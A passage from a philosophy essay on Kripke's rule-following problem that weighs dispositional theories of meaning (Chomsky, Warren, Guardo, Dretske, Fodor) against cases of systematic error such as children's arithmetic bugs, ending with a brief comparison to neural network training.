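Chomsky replied in *Knowledge of Language* (1986) that we ascribe rules to people as part of a scientific theory of an internal state. We test the theory against all the evidence we can find, including what other speakers say, how children acquire language, and perhaps one day what we learn about the brain. The evidence will never exclude every rival theory, but the same is true in physics, and nobody concludes that there are no physical facts. Chomsky also denies that a theory of competence is normative. It describes a person's internal state, and what she does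 depends on that state and on much else.

Kripke demands that the fact about Jones *justify* her answer, but Chomsky thinks people have no reasons for following the rules of their language. Their minds are built so that certain experiences lead them to follow certain rules, and if their minds had been built differently, they would have followed other rules.

Kowalenko objects to answers of this kind in general because they appeal to underlying properties that nobody can observe. We have to infer these properties from what people do, and the sceptic is questioning the basis for that inference. But Boghossian thinks the sceptic allows us every fact about Jones. If so, we can suppose that the scientists have finished their work and ask whether what they found settles what she means.

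Chomsky's method seems to give the wrong result for Smith. He mentions children who say "sleeped" instead of "slept", and observes that we readily credit them with a past-tense rule that differs from ours. This is sensible for grammar, because each child has an internal grammar, and if it produces "sleeped", then "sleeped" is correct by that grammar, whatever adults think. But if we treat Smith the same way, she has an internal rule for "+" that differs from ours, and 28 is correct by her rule. A dispositionalist who uses the notion of competence to explain Smith's error therefore ends up implying that she didn't make one.

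In the *Aspects* passage, Chomsky says that the ideal speaker is unaffected by "errors (random or characteristic)" in applying her knowledge. Smith's errors are characteristic, but they are errors in *applying* knowledge only if Smith has that knowledge, and nothing so far shows that Smith has an internal system that carries.

### Sums with a hundred columns

The distinction between competence and performance works much better for slips than for other errors. A slip can be defined as an answer that differs from the one the speaker would usually give to the same question. This definition works for 68 + 57, but not for long sums.

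Suppose Jones handles each column correctly 99% of the time. She will then get every column right in only about 37% of hundred-column sums (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and in fewer than one in twenty thousand thousand-column sums. She may never give the same answer twice, so we may have no usual answer to compare the rest with. But in almost every column she adds the digits, writes down the units and carries any ten, and if she did this in every column she would reach the sum. We can therefore say that her mistakes depart from her own method, even if most of her answers to long sums are mistakes.

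We can also describe this method without mentioning what she means or intends. We can say which steps are usual without appealing to a designer, so it doesn't matter if, as Kripke might object, an imaginary designer could have wanted the occasional lapse. The dispositionalist still has to explain why the usual steps should matter more than the unusual ones. He may answer that a system computes what it would produce if it ran as it nearly always does. This seems reasonable for slips, but Smith's usual step is to leave out the carry.

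### Bugs in children's arithmetic

Smith's case matters more because children like her are common, as John Seely Brown and Richard Burton discovered in the 1970s while developing computer tutors. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) described the method with examples from addition, and Brown and Burton published their best-known study in 1978.

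One pupil answered 328 + 917 with 1345. He added 8 and 7, wrote down 5, carried 1, and added the 1 to the next column to get 4. Then he added it again to the last column and got 13 instead of 12. Brown and colleagues suggest that a child might make this mistake by counting carries on his fingers and forgetting to lower them. Sums of two-digit numbers have no third column where he could add the 1 again, so he would get them all right, including 68 + 57. His procedure agrees with addition for all numbers below 100 and can give a different result beyond that, so he roughly resembles Kripke's quadder.

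Whenever a column added up to 10 or more, another pupil wrote down the digit he should have carried and left out the other one. He did the same when he multiplied. For much of the school year, his teacher believed his answers were random. Given a word problem about a family's journey, he correctly saw that he had to add 2975 and 1828, but he answered 3191 instead of 4803, so the teacher concluded that he couldn't do word problems either. Brown and colleagues came to think that pupils are very good at following procedures, but often follow the wrong ones.

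They called these faults *bugs*, as in a computer program. To look for them, they wrote out the correct procedure as a network of smaller procedures, such as adding a column or taking a ten from the next column. They then replaced one or more of these with a faulty version, ran the result on a set of problems and compared its answers with the pupil's. Brown and VanLehn (1980) explain in *Repair Theory* that a bug has to predict the digits of the pupil's wrong answers across a whole test.

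VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes a pupil who does not change a zero to a nine when borrowing across it. He answers 305 − 117 with 98 instead of 188 but gets 315 − 117 right. After Burton automated the diagnosis, the researchers analysed the work of thousands of pupils and found 76 different bugs in subtraction alone. Similar studies found 68 in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

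Not every mistake comes from a wrong procedure, or "bug". Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs of this kind failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. But the error objection needs only some people whose mistakes do come from a wrong procedure, and there are many such pupils. Their mistakes, like Smith's, come from the internal system that was supposed to fix what they mean, not from interference with it.

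### A fault in the right procedure, or a different procedure?

Suppose neuroscientists trace every event in Smith's brain as she works out 19 + 19. They describe the mechanism in terms of cells and signals, so their description isn't circular. They find that she adds each column and writes down the units, and that no process corresponds to carrying.

We could describe this mechanism as the usual procedure for addition with one step missing, or as a complete procedure for carryless addition. Both descriptions predict the same answers and the same activity in her brain because they describe the same events, so further research on the mechanism couldn't help us choose between them.

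Brown and colleagues can call Smith's procedure faulty because each procedure in their network has a part that represents its *intent* as well as a part that contains methods for carrying it out. A bug is a method that doesn't achieve what the pupil is trying to do. They remark that they have no automatic way of generating bugs, because bugs depend partly on the pupil's intended goals. Brown and VanLehn likewise describe a slip as something a person did without intending to. These psychologists, like those who study mental arithmetic, can assume that people are trying to add or subtract, but a reductive theory of meaning can't rely on that assumption.

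The researchers also avoid claiming that a correct procedure lies hidden in every pupil. Brown and VanLehn generate bugs by deleting parts of the correct procedure, but they warn that this is only a formal way of describing what pupils do, and that a pupil may never have known the deleted part. VanLehn calls bugs a notation for systematic errors, not an explanation of them. A pupil's procedure can even be described without comparing it to the correct one. In *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018) built a system that works out from a pupil's answers how he has combined basic skills, without a hand-prepared list of faulty variations. They still call the combinations incorrect, but only because they know what the pupil was supposed to be doing.

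Causal facts settle some cases. A second pupil might answer 28 because a drug has blocked the part of his brain that he uses to carry digits. When the drug wears off, he says 38. He has a mechanism for carrying that Smith lacks, and we can discover this without asking what he means. This gives us a good reason to treat him like the tired Jones. But nothing is blocked in Smith's brain, so the reason doesn't apply to her.

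A dispositionalist might do better to look beyond the boy's procedure for adding in columns. In the word problem, he knew he had to combine the two distances to find the length of the whole journey, and he used "+" to do it. He also got 17 + 8 right, possibly by counting on his fingers. So he connected the sign with putting amounts together, and this connection is as much a causal fact about him as his column procedure is. It is probably why we feel so sure that he meant addition.

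But if he had counted the whole journey a mile at a time, he would have got 4803, so his dispositions conflict, as Smith's may when she counts marbles. To say that the column method caused the error, we need a reason to give priority to counting. That reason can't be that counting gives the right answer, and we won't find it in a description of how the boy's brain carries out either method.

### Pupils with half a procedure

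Some pupils make mistakes that don't fit either description. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, discusses a bug called Always-Borrow-Left, which he had found in 6 of 375 pupils with bugs. These pupils borrow from the leftmost column, whichever column needs the ten. Given 365 − 109, they borrow from the 3 instead of the 6 and get 166 instead of 256.

VanLehn traces the bug to the textbooks, which introduced borrowing with two-column problems only. In these problems, the next column to the left is also the leftmost, so the examples fit two rules, much as Jones's past sums fit both addition and quaddition. He suggests that a cautious pupil combines the rules and learns to borrow from the column that is both next on the left and leftmost. In her first three-column problem, no column is both, so she gets stuck and improvises. She might drop one requirement and borrow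 from either the 3 or the 6, or she might skip the step, which would give 266.

On one test, which VanLehn reproduces, a pupil seems to have done all three: the pupil skipped the step in three problems, borrowed from the right column in two, and borrowed from the leftmost column in seven. Researchers had already noticed that bugs often come and go within days, and sometimes in the middle of a test. VanLehn explains this by supposing that the pupil's underlying procedure is stable but incomplete, and that only the improvisations change.

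If he is right, this pupil's internal system gives no answer to 365 − 109. A theory that identified what she means by "−" with the function her system computes would then imply that neither 166 nor 256 is right or wrong for her. But her teacher would mark 166 wrong, and she would probably agree.

The case also weakens the comparison with language. Chomsky can explain why children in the same community acquire much the same grammar by saying that they start with similar minds. But many children given similar lessons in subtraction learn different procedures, and some learn only an incomplete one. Their shared nature doesn't seem to be enough to lead them all to subtraction, so a dispositionalist can't rely on it to settle which function a pupil means when her own procedure doesn't specify a next step.

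## Normal functioning and stable answers: Warren's theory and its critics

The most developed recent dispositional theory again appeals to the speaker's circumstances. In *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), Jared Warren asks what Jones would nearly always say, and keep saying when she checked her work, while her mind was functioning normally. He does not look for conditions in which she could never make a mistake. ("Kripkenstein" is a common name for the sceptic whom Kripke found in Wittgenstein.) Guardo thinks the theory fails, but he uses it as his main example because he thinks it reflects the whole current debate.

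### Normal, general and stable

Warren puts three conditions on the dispositions that fix meaning:

- A situation is *normal* if nothing outside or inside the speaker is interfering with her general cognitive functioning.
- A disposition is *general* if she responds in that way in the overwhelming majority of situations of a given class.
- An answer is *stable* if the share of other answers tends to zero as she makes more and more independent attempts at the same question.

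On Warren's theory, Jones means addition by "+" if and only if she has a general disposition to give the sum, as a stable answer, in normal situations. This disposition must be "overwhelming", which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy means that we should be nearly certain she will give the sum, though she might not. For numbers too long to add in a lifetime, Warren relies on Jones's dispositions to carry out the separate steps of the addition.

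These conditions concern such things as drink, exhaustion, chemicals in the air and how often Jones gives a certain answer. None of them involves what she believes or intends. Warren therefore says that normality "isn't semantic or intentional or otherwise problematically question-begging".

Taken literally, the stability condition is too strict. If Jones gets 68 + 57 wrong in one out of every hundred independent attempts, the share of wrong answers will approach 1% as she continues. The condition is more plausible if we apply it to the answer she settles on after checking. Suppose she does the sum three times and keeps the answer she gets at least twice. The chance that she fails to settle on 125 is then about 3 in 10,000, and it shrinks towards zero as she adds checks.

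### Jones on Friday, and Smith on any day

When Jones forgets to carry late on a Friday and answers 115, her exhaustion is interfering with her general cognitive functioning, so the situation is not normal and the answer doesn't count. We don't need to decide exactly how tired she has to be. If she is only slightly tired and we call the situation normal, she will still answer 125 in the overwhelming majority of such situations and go back to 125 when she checks.

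Warren's example, which Berg quotes, is a man named Ludwig who forgets to carry the 1 in the seventeenth step of a long sum. Ludwig has made a mistake because in normal situations he has a general and stable disposition to carry at that step. As with Jones's hundred-column sums, we compare each step with what Ludwig usually does there.

Smith, who never carries, passes all three tests with the wrong answer. She is sober and well rested, and the air is clean. She answers 19 + 19 with 28 in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and she gets 28 again every time she checks, which makes her answer steadier than Jones's. Warren's explanation of Ludwig's mistake doesn't help, because she has no disposition to carry at any step. His theory seems to imply that she means carryless addition by "+" and that 28 is correct.

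Warren defines normality by *general* cognitive functioning, which protects him from circularity. Alcohol affects memory, attention and speech, so we can tell that it interferes with functioning without knowing what the drinker means by "+". But Smith's ignorance of carrying affects only her sums, so Warren can't count it as interference in this sense.

### What counts as interference

Even the general notion of a normal situation may be circular. Berg points out that a speaker's dispositions would be different without oxygen, yet nobody would say that oxygen interferes with her thinking. If we don't count oxygen as an interfering factor because people add properly when they have it, we have defined normal situations as those in which the speaker adds.

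Warren decides what is normal by looking at the situations in which the speaker's general cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. Human brains evolved in air that contained oxygen, so a lack of oxygen is abnormal. Berg doubts that this answer is persuasive but doesn't press the point. Warren's answer does supply a standard that we can state without mentioning meaning, and evolutionary theories of content rely on a similar one.

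But this standard fails to exclude some conditions that cause mistakes, such as the darkness in which the walker calls a cow "horse". Human eyes and brains evolved on a planet where it is dark for about half the time. Darkness also doesn't interfere with her general cognitive functioning, since she could recite a poem or plan her journey home as well as ever. We could add the condition that she must be able to see clearly, but it doesn't follow from Warren's definition of normality.

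Generality might exclude the mistake instead. When the walker meets a cow, she usually calls it a cow. But this works only if we put all her meetings with cows into one class. In the narrower class of meetings with horsey-looking cows on dark nights, her disposition to say "horse" is as general as any other. Berg raises this difficulty for the whole theory, because Warren has to say which situations belong together, and he can't group them by what the speaker means.

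Berg also objects that if dispositions in normal situations fix what a speaker means in abnormal ones, the theory is appealing to ideal conditions and is therefore circular. That doesn't seem to follow. A theory can say that Jones's sober dispositions fix what her word means on all occasions, including when she is drunk. It would be circular only if we needed to know what her word meant to say which situations were normal.

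### A rule about prime-numbered attempts

Because Warren allows for a few wrong answers, a sceptic can try to propose a rival meaning under which only a few of the speaker's answers are wrong. Berg defines a function that agrees with quaddition on prime-numbered attempts and with addition on all others. Under this rule the right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 on the first attempt, 5 on the second and third, 125 on the fourth, 5 on the fifth, and so on.

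Suppose Jones answers 125 every time. If she means Berg's function, she is wrong on every prime-numbered attempt. But primes make up 25% of the first 100 numbers, 12.3% of the first 10,000 and 7.8% of the first million, and their share tends to zero. So the share of her answers that break Berg's rule also tends to zero, and we can't use the stability test to show that she means addition instead. For the same reason, a speaker who answered 5 on every prime-numbered attempt would pass the stability test for addition.

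Berg thinks that Berg's rule passes the generality test too, since it agrees with addition in the overwhelming number of cases.

This is true only in the long run. Nobody will do the same sum a million times, and in the first hundred attempts Jones would be wrong a quarter of the time, which is too often to count as overwhelming success. But the sceptic can choose rarer exceptions. If the rule departs from addition only on attempts 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, Jones breaks it twice in her first hundred attempts and six times in her first million.

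The dispositionalist could answer that addition fits Jones's answers perfectly, while the rival rules have exceptions. This works if she never slips. But if she answers 115 on her seventh attempt, the function that fits best is one that gives 115 on that attempt, and her slip counts as correct. Warren tolerated exceptions to avoid this result.

A better reply is that Jones doesn't keep count of her attempts. We could require that the function she means depend only on things that affect her answers, such as the two numbers in the question. This excludes Berg's rule without mentioning meaning, but it would give the wrong result for other words. The chemical difference between gold and iron pyrites may have no effect on what a speaker calls "gold", yet we still think the word applies only to gold.

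Berg took the idea for his example from Guardo's *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* (2023), which argues that the sceptic's doubt extends to familiar sums as well as new ones, contrary to what philosophers usually suppose. On Guardo's view, the sceptic can question "125" even if Jones has answered 68 + 57 many times before, because the correct answer is the one that agrees with what she intended, not with what she said. Guardo then argues that her dispositions lack the structure needed to answer the sceptic if they have no temporal qualification, and that the theory begs the question if they have one.

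### Elms and unicorns

Berg also gives examples of people who make mistakes in perfectly good conditions. Like the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a speaker may be unable to tell elms from beeches. She calls both kinds of tree "elm" even when she is sober and attentive on a clear day. Warren's theory implies that her word means *elm or beech*. Yet she may insist that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them.

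If she instead mixes up the two names at random, she has no general disposition to apply either. Warren's theory then implies that she means nothing by "elm" or "beech", which also seems wrong. The pupil who borrowed from different columns during one subtraction test may be a real case of this.

A natural reply is that she is disposed to defer to people who know about trees. Berg notes that Warren seems to allow for something like this in his book *Shadows of Syntax*, but objects that the standard of correctness then lies outside the speaker, so her own dispositions no longer determine what she means. Deferring is still one of her dispositions, and a dispositionalist could accept that meaning depends partly on other people. But the dispositionalist would then have to say which of a botanist's dispositions fix the meaning of "elm", because botanists make mistakes too.

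Berg's unicorn example is less troubling. A speaker who has heard unicorns described sees some white horses in the distance and calls them "unicorns". Her actual use of the word can't explain what she means, because there are no unicorns for her to apply it to. But a speaker can have a disposition she never exercises, so the dispositionalist can appeal to what she *would* call a unicorn if she met a white, horse-like animal with one horn. He would still have to exclude a horse with a horn glued to its head.

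Warren admits that he may not have excluded every mistake, since "some rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net". He also mentions Boghossian's argument that nobody can describe, without begging the question, a class of situations in which error is impossible. Berg thinks Warren's admission is fatal to the theory. If dispositions in normal situations determine what is correct, he asks, what makes an answer given in a normal situation a mistake?

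Warren has an answer as long as such mistakes are rare. An occasional slip in a normal situation is wrong because it differs from what the speaker would say in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. This doesn't work for Smith or for the woman who calls beeches "elms", because they would give their mistaken answers in the overwhelming majority of normal situations.

### Excluding every rival function

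Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu, in their Stanford Encyclopedia entry, make an objection that doesn't depend on unusual speakers. Suppose Jones has exactly the disposition that Warren describes. She might mean addition and be answering correctly, or she might mean some other function and be answering incorrectly whenever the two functions differ. There are infinitely many such functions. Miller and Sultanescu ask how a description of normal situations could exclude all of them without including the condition that Jones means addition.

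One could reply that these critics have confused two ways of excluding a possibility. "This glass contains H2O but no water" isn't a logical contradiction, but it can't be true, because water is H2O. Similarly, if meaning addition consists in having Warren's disposition, Jones can't have it and mean something else, even though saying that she does implies no contradiction. The theory would exclude all the rival functions together, so nobody would have to rule out each one separately.

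Miller and Sultanescu consider this reply in a note to the entry and think it misses the point. They accept that the disposition might determine meaning without logically excluding the alternatives. But they ask what entitles the dispositionalist to claim he can describe the right disposition in wholly non-semantic terms, without presupposing that Jones means addition.

This version of the objection is harder to dismiss but also less decisive. Warren has offered such a description, and it gives the right result for Jones, at least if we set aside functions like Berg's. But Jones has many other dispositions, and we still need a reason to believe that the one Warren describes constitutes her meaning.

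### Why the sober dispositions?

Guardo calls this the privilege argument, and he develops it from brief remarks by Boghossian and by Anandi Hattiangadi. Suppose that Jones reliably stops carrying when she is drunk. Even while sober, she is disposed to answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57 when sober, and to answer 115 if asked when drunk. She has the second disposition before she drinks anything, just as a glass is fragile even when it isn't falling.

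According to one theory, Jones means whatever function fits her sober dispositions, which is addition. According to another, she means whatever function fits her drunken dispositions, which is carryless addition, and she makes mistakes when she is sober. The second theory is absurd, but it isn't circular, since we can describe drunkenness by her blood alcohol level. A defender of the first theory has to explain why the sober dispositions fix what she means and the drunken ones don't.

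The privilege argument differs from the error objection, because even a theory that assigned the right function to everybody would still face it. Guardo grants, for the sake of argument, that Warren has dealt with both error and finitude. Warren would then have shown only that if the correct way to use a word is the way we are disposed to use it in normal situations, we aren't hopelessly wrong about how to use most of our words, and not that correctness consists in matching those dispositions.

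Conversely, the error objection would have no force against someone who accepts that "+" does not stand for addition. But we could still ask why they chose those dispositions and not others.

Guardo argues that we make such demands of other reductions too. Neuroscientists who say that our general knowledge of the world is stored in certain parts of the neocortex can point to patients with damage there and to brain scans. A dispositionalist should similarly show how the dispositions he has chosen account for the main features of meaning, above all the fact that some uses of a word are correct.

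Guardo's "ought" applies only to people who want to tell the truth or to communicate, so he doesn't assume that meaning imposes duties on anyone. Dispositionalists already accept that someone who means addition and wants to give the true answer to 68 + 57 ought to say 125.

### Right, ideal and standard answers

Guardo considers three ways to justify the choice.

It would be circular for the dispositionalist to say that the sober dispositions count because they produce the *right* answers. 125 is the right answer only if Jones means addition, and on this theory she means addition only if her sober dispositions are the ones that count. We can begin from the belief that 125 is right, just as chemists investigating what water is could begin from the fact that ice floats. But the theory must explain why 125 is right and can't use its being right as a premise. Berg contrasts this with the view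 that an answer is correct if it agrees with what other speakers say. That view may be false, but it at least offers a criterion of correctness.

According to Guardo, Warren discusses one of the passages in Boghossian that inspired the privilege argument, and Warren's first answer looks like a version of this one. Guardo also thinks that once Warren has dealt with error and finitude, he assumes that dispositions to use "+" explain its meaning. This assumption is the target of the privilege argument.

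The dispositionalist might instead say that the sober dispositions count because they show what Jones would say in ideal conditions. Guardo replies that conditions can be made ideal in more than one way. An enlarged brain would give Jones properties she doesn't have now, while unlimited time and paper would not stop speakers like Smith from giving wrong answers.

A third set of ideal conditions might avoid both problems, but the privilege argument would then apply to the choice between sets of conditions. Guardo accepts that we could prefer the third set to the enlarged brain, because what a speaker means depends on what she is like now. But our only reason to prefer it to the unlimited paper would be that it leads everyone to add, and that matters only if "+" stands for addition.

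Guardo finds it more promising to appeal to *standard* conditions, those in which people usually speak. Jones is usually sober, which gives us a reason independent of addition to prefer her sober dispositions. But Guardo objects, first, that it isn't obvious why giving an answer in the usual conditions should make it correct. Second, for very long sums, the answer Jones would give in standard conditions is often wrong. Warren can get the right answer only by combining her dispositions for the single columns, and these don't amount to a disposition to give the sum. Guardo compares having them to buying the bricks for a house instead of the house. He asks why the single-column dispositions should count for more than her real disposition to give a wrong answer.

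The second objection has a reasonable reply. When Jones gives a wrong answer to a sum with a thousand columns, she reaches it one column at a time. Her dispositions for single columns therefore explain most of what she writes, which is a causal reason to treat those dispositions as more basic.

The dispositionalist could say something similar about drink. Alcohol produces Jones's drunken answers by removing one step from her sober method, whereas her sober answers don't come from her drunken method. Her sober dispositions also explain more of her life, including how she keeps accounts with colleagues who use the same sign. This is close to the kind of evidence Guardo expects from neuroscientists, but he could still ask why the dispositions that explain most should also determine what is *correct*. The reply also gives the wrong result for Smith, whose failure to carry is no less basic than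 the rest of her method and explains most of what she does with "+".

### Replies since 2023

In 2021 Guardo complained that dispositionalists had mostly ignored the privilege argument. Several more recent proposals bear on the choice between dispositions, though not all were meant to answer that argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Jackman argued in 2024 that a theory based on all of a speaker's dispositions together can survive Kripke's objections. Such a theory doesn't have to favor her sober dispositions at the start, but we can still ask why more entrenched dispositions should prevail when they conflict with others. If Smith's habit is more entrenched than anything else she is disposed to say about "+", Jackman's view may not treat it as a mistake.

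In a 2023 book, James Shaw looks instead at the functions themselves. He holds that we mean addition because it is "the most regular and uniform continuation of the clearly good applications we make". He was inspired by David Lewis's proposal that some properties are more natural than others and so easier to mean. Quaddition treats large numbers differently from small ones, which makes it less natural than addition. Boghossian doubts that any notion of naturalness applies to both physical properties and mathematical functions, but Shaw relies only on our ordinary notions of regularity and uniformity.

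This would deal with quaddition and with Berg's rule about prime-numbered attempts. It is less helpful with Smith, because her rule isn't obviously less regular than ours. Her rule treats almost every column alike and has one step fewer. If 28 is among her "clearly good" answers, Shaw's principle seems to favour carryless addition, and if it isn't, a reductive theory would have to explain why not.

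Guardo has since defended his own dispositional theory in *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* (2025). He accepts the sceptic's conclusion that no standards of correctness govern our use of words, but denies that this would make communication impossible. He proposes treating meaning as agreement between speakers' dispositions or, for someone living alone, as the stability of her own. The privilege argument doesn't count against this theory, because Guardo no longer claims that any set of dispositions determines which answers are correct. But he also gives up the distinction that dispositionalists had to explain to meet the error objection. He can say that Smith's answer of 28 differs from her teacher's, but not that she got the sum wrong by the standard of what she meant.

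## Learning periods and training data as what fixes meaning

Guardo asks what privileges a speaker's sober dispositions over her drunken ones. One possible answer is that her teachers gave her the sober ones. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske proposed that a sign gets its meaning while the speaker is learning to use it, in conditions that a teacher keeps free of error. On this view, she makes a mistake if she later applies the sign to something outside that meaning. The ideal conditions are then part of her history, and we can try to state them without mentioning what she believes or means now.

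### What the pupil learns

Dretske starts from a strict notion of information, which he summarizes in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if:

the probability that s is F, given r and k, is 1, but given k alone it is less than 1

Here k stands for whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability that there is some, given the gauge's reading, is 1. A probability of 0.94 is not enough. If you draw a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red until you look. The connection must also be lawful. If two rooms happen to be at 72°F, a thermometer in one carries no information about the other.

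On this definition there is no false information, because a signal can't carry the information that s is F unless s is F. But beliefs can be false, so Dretske needs more than information to explain meaning. He compares the brain to a map. A patch of blue ink means that there is water in a certain place because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information. If a careless mapmaker puts a blue patch in the middle of a desert, it still means that there is water there.

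Dretske thinks patterns of activity in the brain acquire meanings through learning, without anyone assigning them. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and tells her when she identifies them correctly. Once she can reliably pick out the birds, a structure in her brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure has responded without that information, and she has a false belief.

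Suppose Neil calls a cow "horse" on a dark night. He learned the word from a farmer who showed him various animals at midday and corrected him until he applied it to all the horses and nothing else. On the learning-period view, his symbol means *horse*, so he is wrong about the cow.

Dretske's theory improves on the paddock full of horses, because we could choose horses for the paddock only if we already knew what Neil's symbol meant. On his theory, the relevant animals are the ones Neil grew up around, and we can look up which animals the farmer owned without knowing what the symbol means.

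The lessons alone don't fully determine what a word means. A child who learns "water" from samples of water is also looking at something that contains oxygen atoms. Dretske asks why her word doesn't mean *thing containing oxygen atoms*. He answers that we can test her with rust or air, which also contain oxygen. She won't call them "water", which shows that she is not sensitive to oxygen. What she has learned depends on which properties of the samples cause her to respond.

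### The cow that missed the lessons

Jerry Fodor called Dretske's proposal "ingenious but hopeless" in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). His main objection concerns things the pupil could have encountered during the lessons but didn't. He states it with letters, but it applies directly to Neil.

A year after his lessons, Neil calls a cow "horse" at dusk. Presumably he would have done the same if the farmer had led that cow past him at dusk in the final week of teaching. So even during the lessons, his symbol depended on horses or horsey-looking cows at dusk, and nobody noticed because the lessons took place at midday. If the symbol means whatever it carried information about during the lessons, the disjunction problem returns, because the symbol covers the cow and Neil has made no mistake.

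Dretske can't reply that only the animals Neil actually saw are relevant, because his definition of information requires a lawful connection, which has consequences for cases that never arise. His answer about oxygen relies on such cases too, since the child may never have seen rust during her lessons. Fodor adds that Dretske accepts the same reasoning about someone who lives on a planet with both H2O and a lookalike, XYZ, but learns "water" only from samples of XYZ. According to Dretske, that person's concept covers both liquids. But then Neil's concept should cover both horses and the cow.

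A better reply might draw on Dretske's account of measuring instruments. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, but we ignore that possibility when we say the needle carries information about voltage. Dretske calls such background assumptions channel conditions, and he admits that there is something "arbitrary or pragmatic" about what we hold fixed. If we hold the daylight fixed, Neil's symbol did carry information about horses during the lessons.

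But if we may ignore what Neil would have said at dusk during the lessons, we may also ignore what he would say at dusk now. His history then adds nothing to the familiar proposal that meaning depends on what speakers say in good light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Fodor with a further objection to that proposal. Even if a sign means *dog* in good light, we still need a reason to think that it means the same in bad light.

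### What the teacher would have corrected

Fodor suggests a reply for Dretske. If Neil had called a cow "horse" during the lessons, the farmer would have corrected him, but the farmer would never have corrected him for calling a horse "horse". This difference might exclude cows from the meaning of Neil's symbol.

Fodor thinks that neither he nor Dretske can accept this solution. Dretske's theory was supposed to derive meaning from the connection between signs and things, but the solution makes meaning depend on what the farmer would approve of. It also relies on the farmer's intention to teach Neil a word for horses, so the theory is no longer reductive.

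We could try to leave out the farmer's intentions and describe only his behaviour. He shakes his head when Neil says "horse" to certain animals, and we can record this without saying what he means by it. But at dusk the farmer might himself have taken the cow for a horse and nodded. If his nods and shakes fix the content of Neil's symbol, the symbol applies to every cow that would have fooled him. To exclude those cows, we would have to appeal to what the farmer was trying to teach, or to what he would have done in ideal conditions.

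### When does learning end?

Fodor also objects that learning has no principled stopping point. People adjust their use of words all their lives, and children use words both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before their usage becomes stable.

The vague boundary between learning a symbol and having learned it is a problem because, unlike the boundaries of many useful distinctions, it has to separate truth from falsity. Suppose Neil calls a donkey "horse" on a Tuesday. If he is still learning, his response helps determine what the symbol means, so the symbol may cover donkeys. If he finished learning on Monday, the same response is a mistake, even though nothing about Neil or the donkey need differ between the two cases.

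Robert Cummins adds in *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989) that creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. We could stipulate that learning ends only when the learner stops making mistakes, but then perhaps nobody has ever finished learning to identify anything.

Fodor's remaining complaint is that the theory covers only learned signs. If some of our ideas are innate, they had no learning period, so the theory can't explain how they could misrepresent anything. This matters less to the error objection, since it leaves open how words like "horse" get their meaning. The cow at dusk is a more serious problem, because it would arise even if everyone agreed exactly when Neil's lessons ended.

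### From lessons to functions

In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske used functions instead of a learning period to explain error. A fuel gauge's function is to indicate how much fuel is in the tank. If someone fills the tank with water, the gauge still has that function, so it misrepresents the tank as full of fuel. This explanation can apply to innate signs as well as learned ones.

It is hard to say which function a thing has. Dretske's example is a kind of marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets steer the bacteria towards magnetic north and therefore downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. Southern bacteria have their magnets the other way round. If we move a southern bacterium to the North Atlantic, it swims up and dies. If the function of its magnets is to indicate where there is water without oxygen, they misrepresented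 where that water is, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, they worked correctly.

Dretske thinks such a simple creature gives us no reason to choose the first description, so he imagines one that also has a temperature sensor, and an inner state R that makes it change direction in response to either detector. Surface water is generally warmer than the water below, so by heading for colder water the creature also avoids the oxygen near the surface. R doesn't depend on the magnetic field alone or on temperature alone. Someone could still say that R indicates "a change in the field or in the temperature". But if the creature can learn to use new cues, this list keeps changing, and only the oxygen-free water remains the same. Dretske concludes that R has the function of indicating oxygen-free water.

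This helps explain why Neil's symbol is about something out in the field rather than patterns of light on his retina, but not why it is about horses rather than horses or cows, since horses and cows are both out in the field. Cummins makes the same point with mice and shrews. He also notes that, for Dretske, a sign has the function of indicating something only if it would vary with that thing in optimal conditions. So these functions depend on ideal conditions, which we still have to specify.

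Dretske's 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*, brought learning back but did not require a teacher. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a bar when a lamp is on. Some state of the rat's brain already occurs when the lamp is on, and conditioning makes that state cause the rat to press the bar. On Dretske's account, conditioning creates this link *because* the state indicates that the lamp is on, and so the state acquires the function of indicating this. If the state later occurs when the lamp is off, it misrepresents the lamp as on.

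This is an improvement in two respects. A machine can deliver the food, so we need not mention anyone's intentions. The state's content also helps explain what the rat does, since the state would not have come to control the bar-pressing if it had indicated something else.

Suppose that a flash of sunlight would have produced the same state in the rat as the lamp did, but no sunlight entered the laboratory during conditioning. We could say that content depends on what the learner responds to, so the state indicated *lamp or sunlight* all along and the rat makes no mistake when the sun comes out. Or we could say that content depends on what the machine rewards, so the rat is mistaken, because pressing the bar during a flash of sunlight would not have produced any food, just as the farmer would have corrected Neil about a cow.

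### A pupil whose lessons are on file

Artificial neural networks let us state Dretske's proposal more exactly. A network contains many adjustable numbers, and training changes them so that the network scores better on a set of examples. After training, the numbers stay fixed until someone trains the network again. The engineers can keep a copy of every example and of the program that calculated the score.

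A neural network's training has a clear end. Fodor could still object that the end point is arbitrary, since it may depend only on when the engineers ran out of money, and many networks go through several rounds of training. But we no longer have to guess how the learner would have responded to a cow at dusk during training, because we can save a copy of the network partway through and test it on one.

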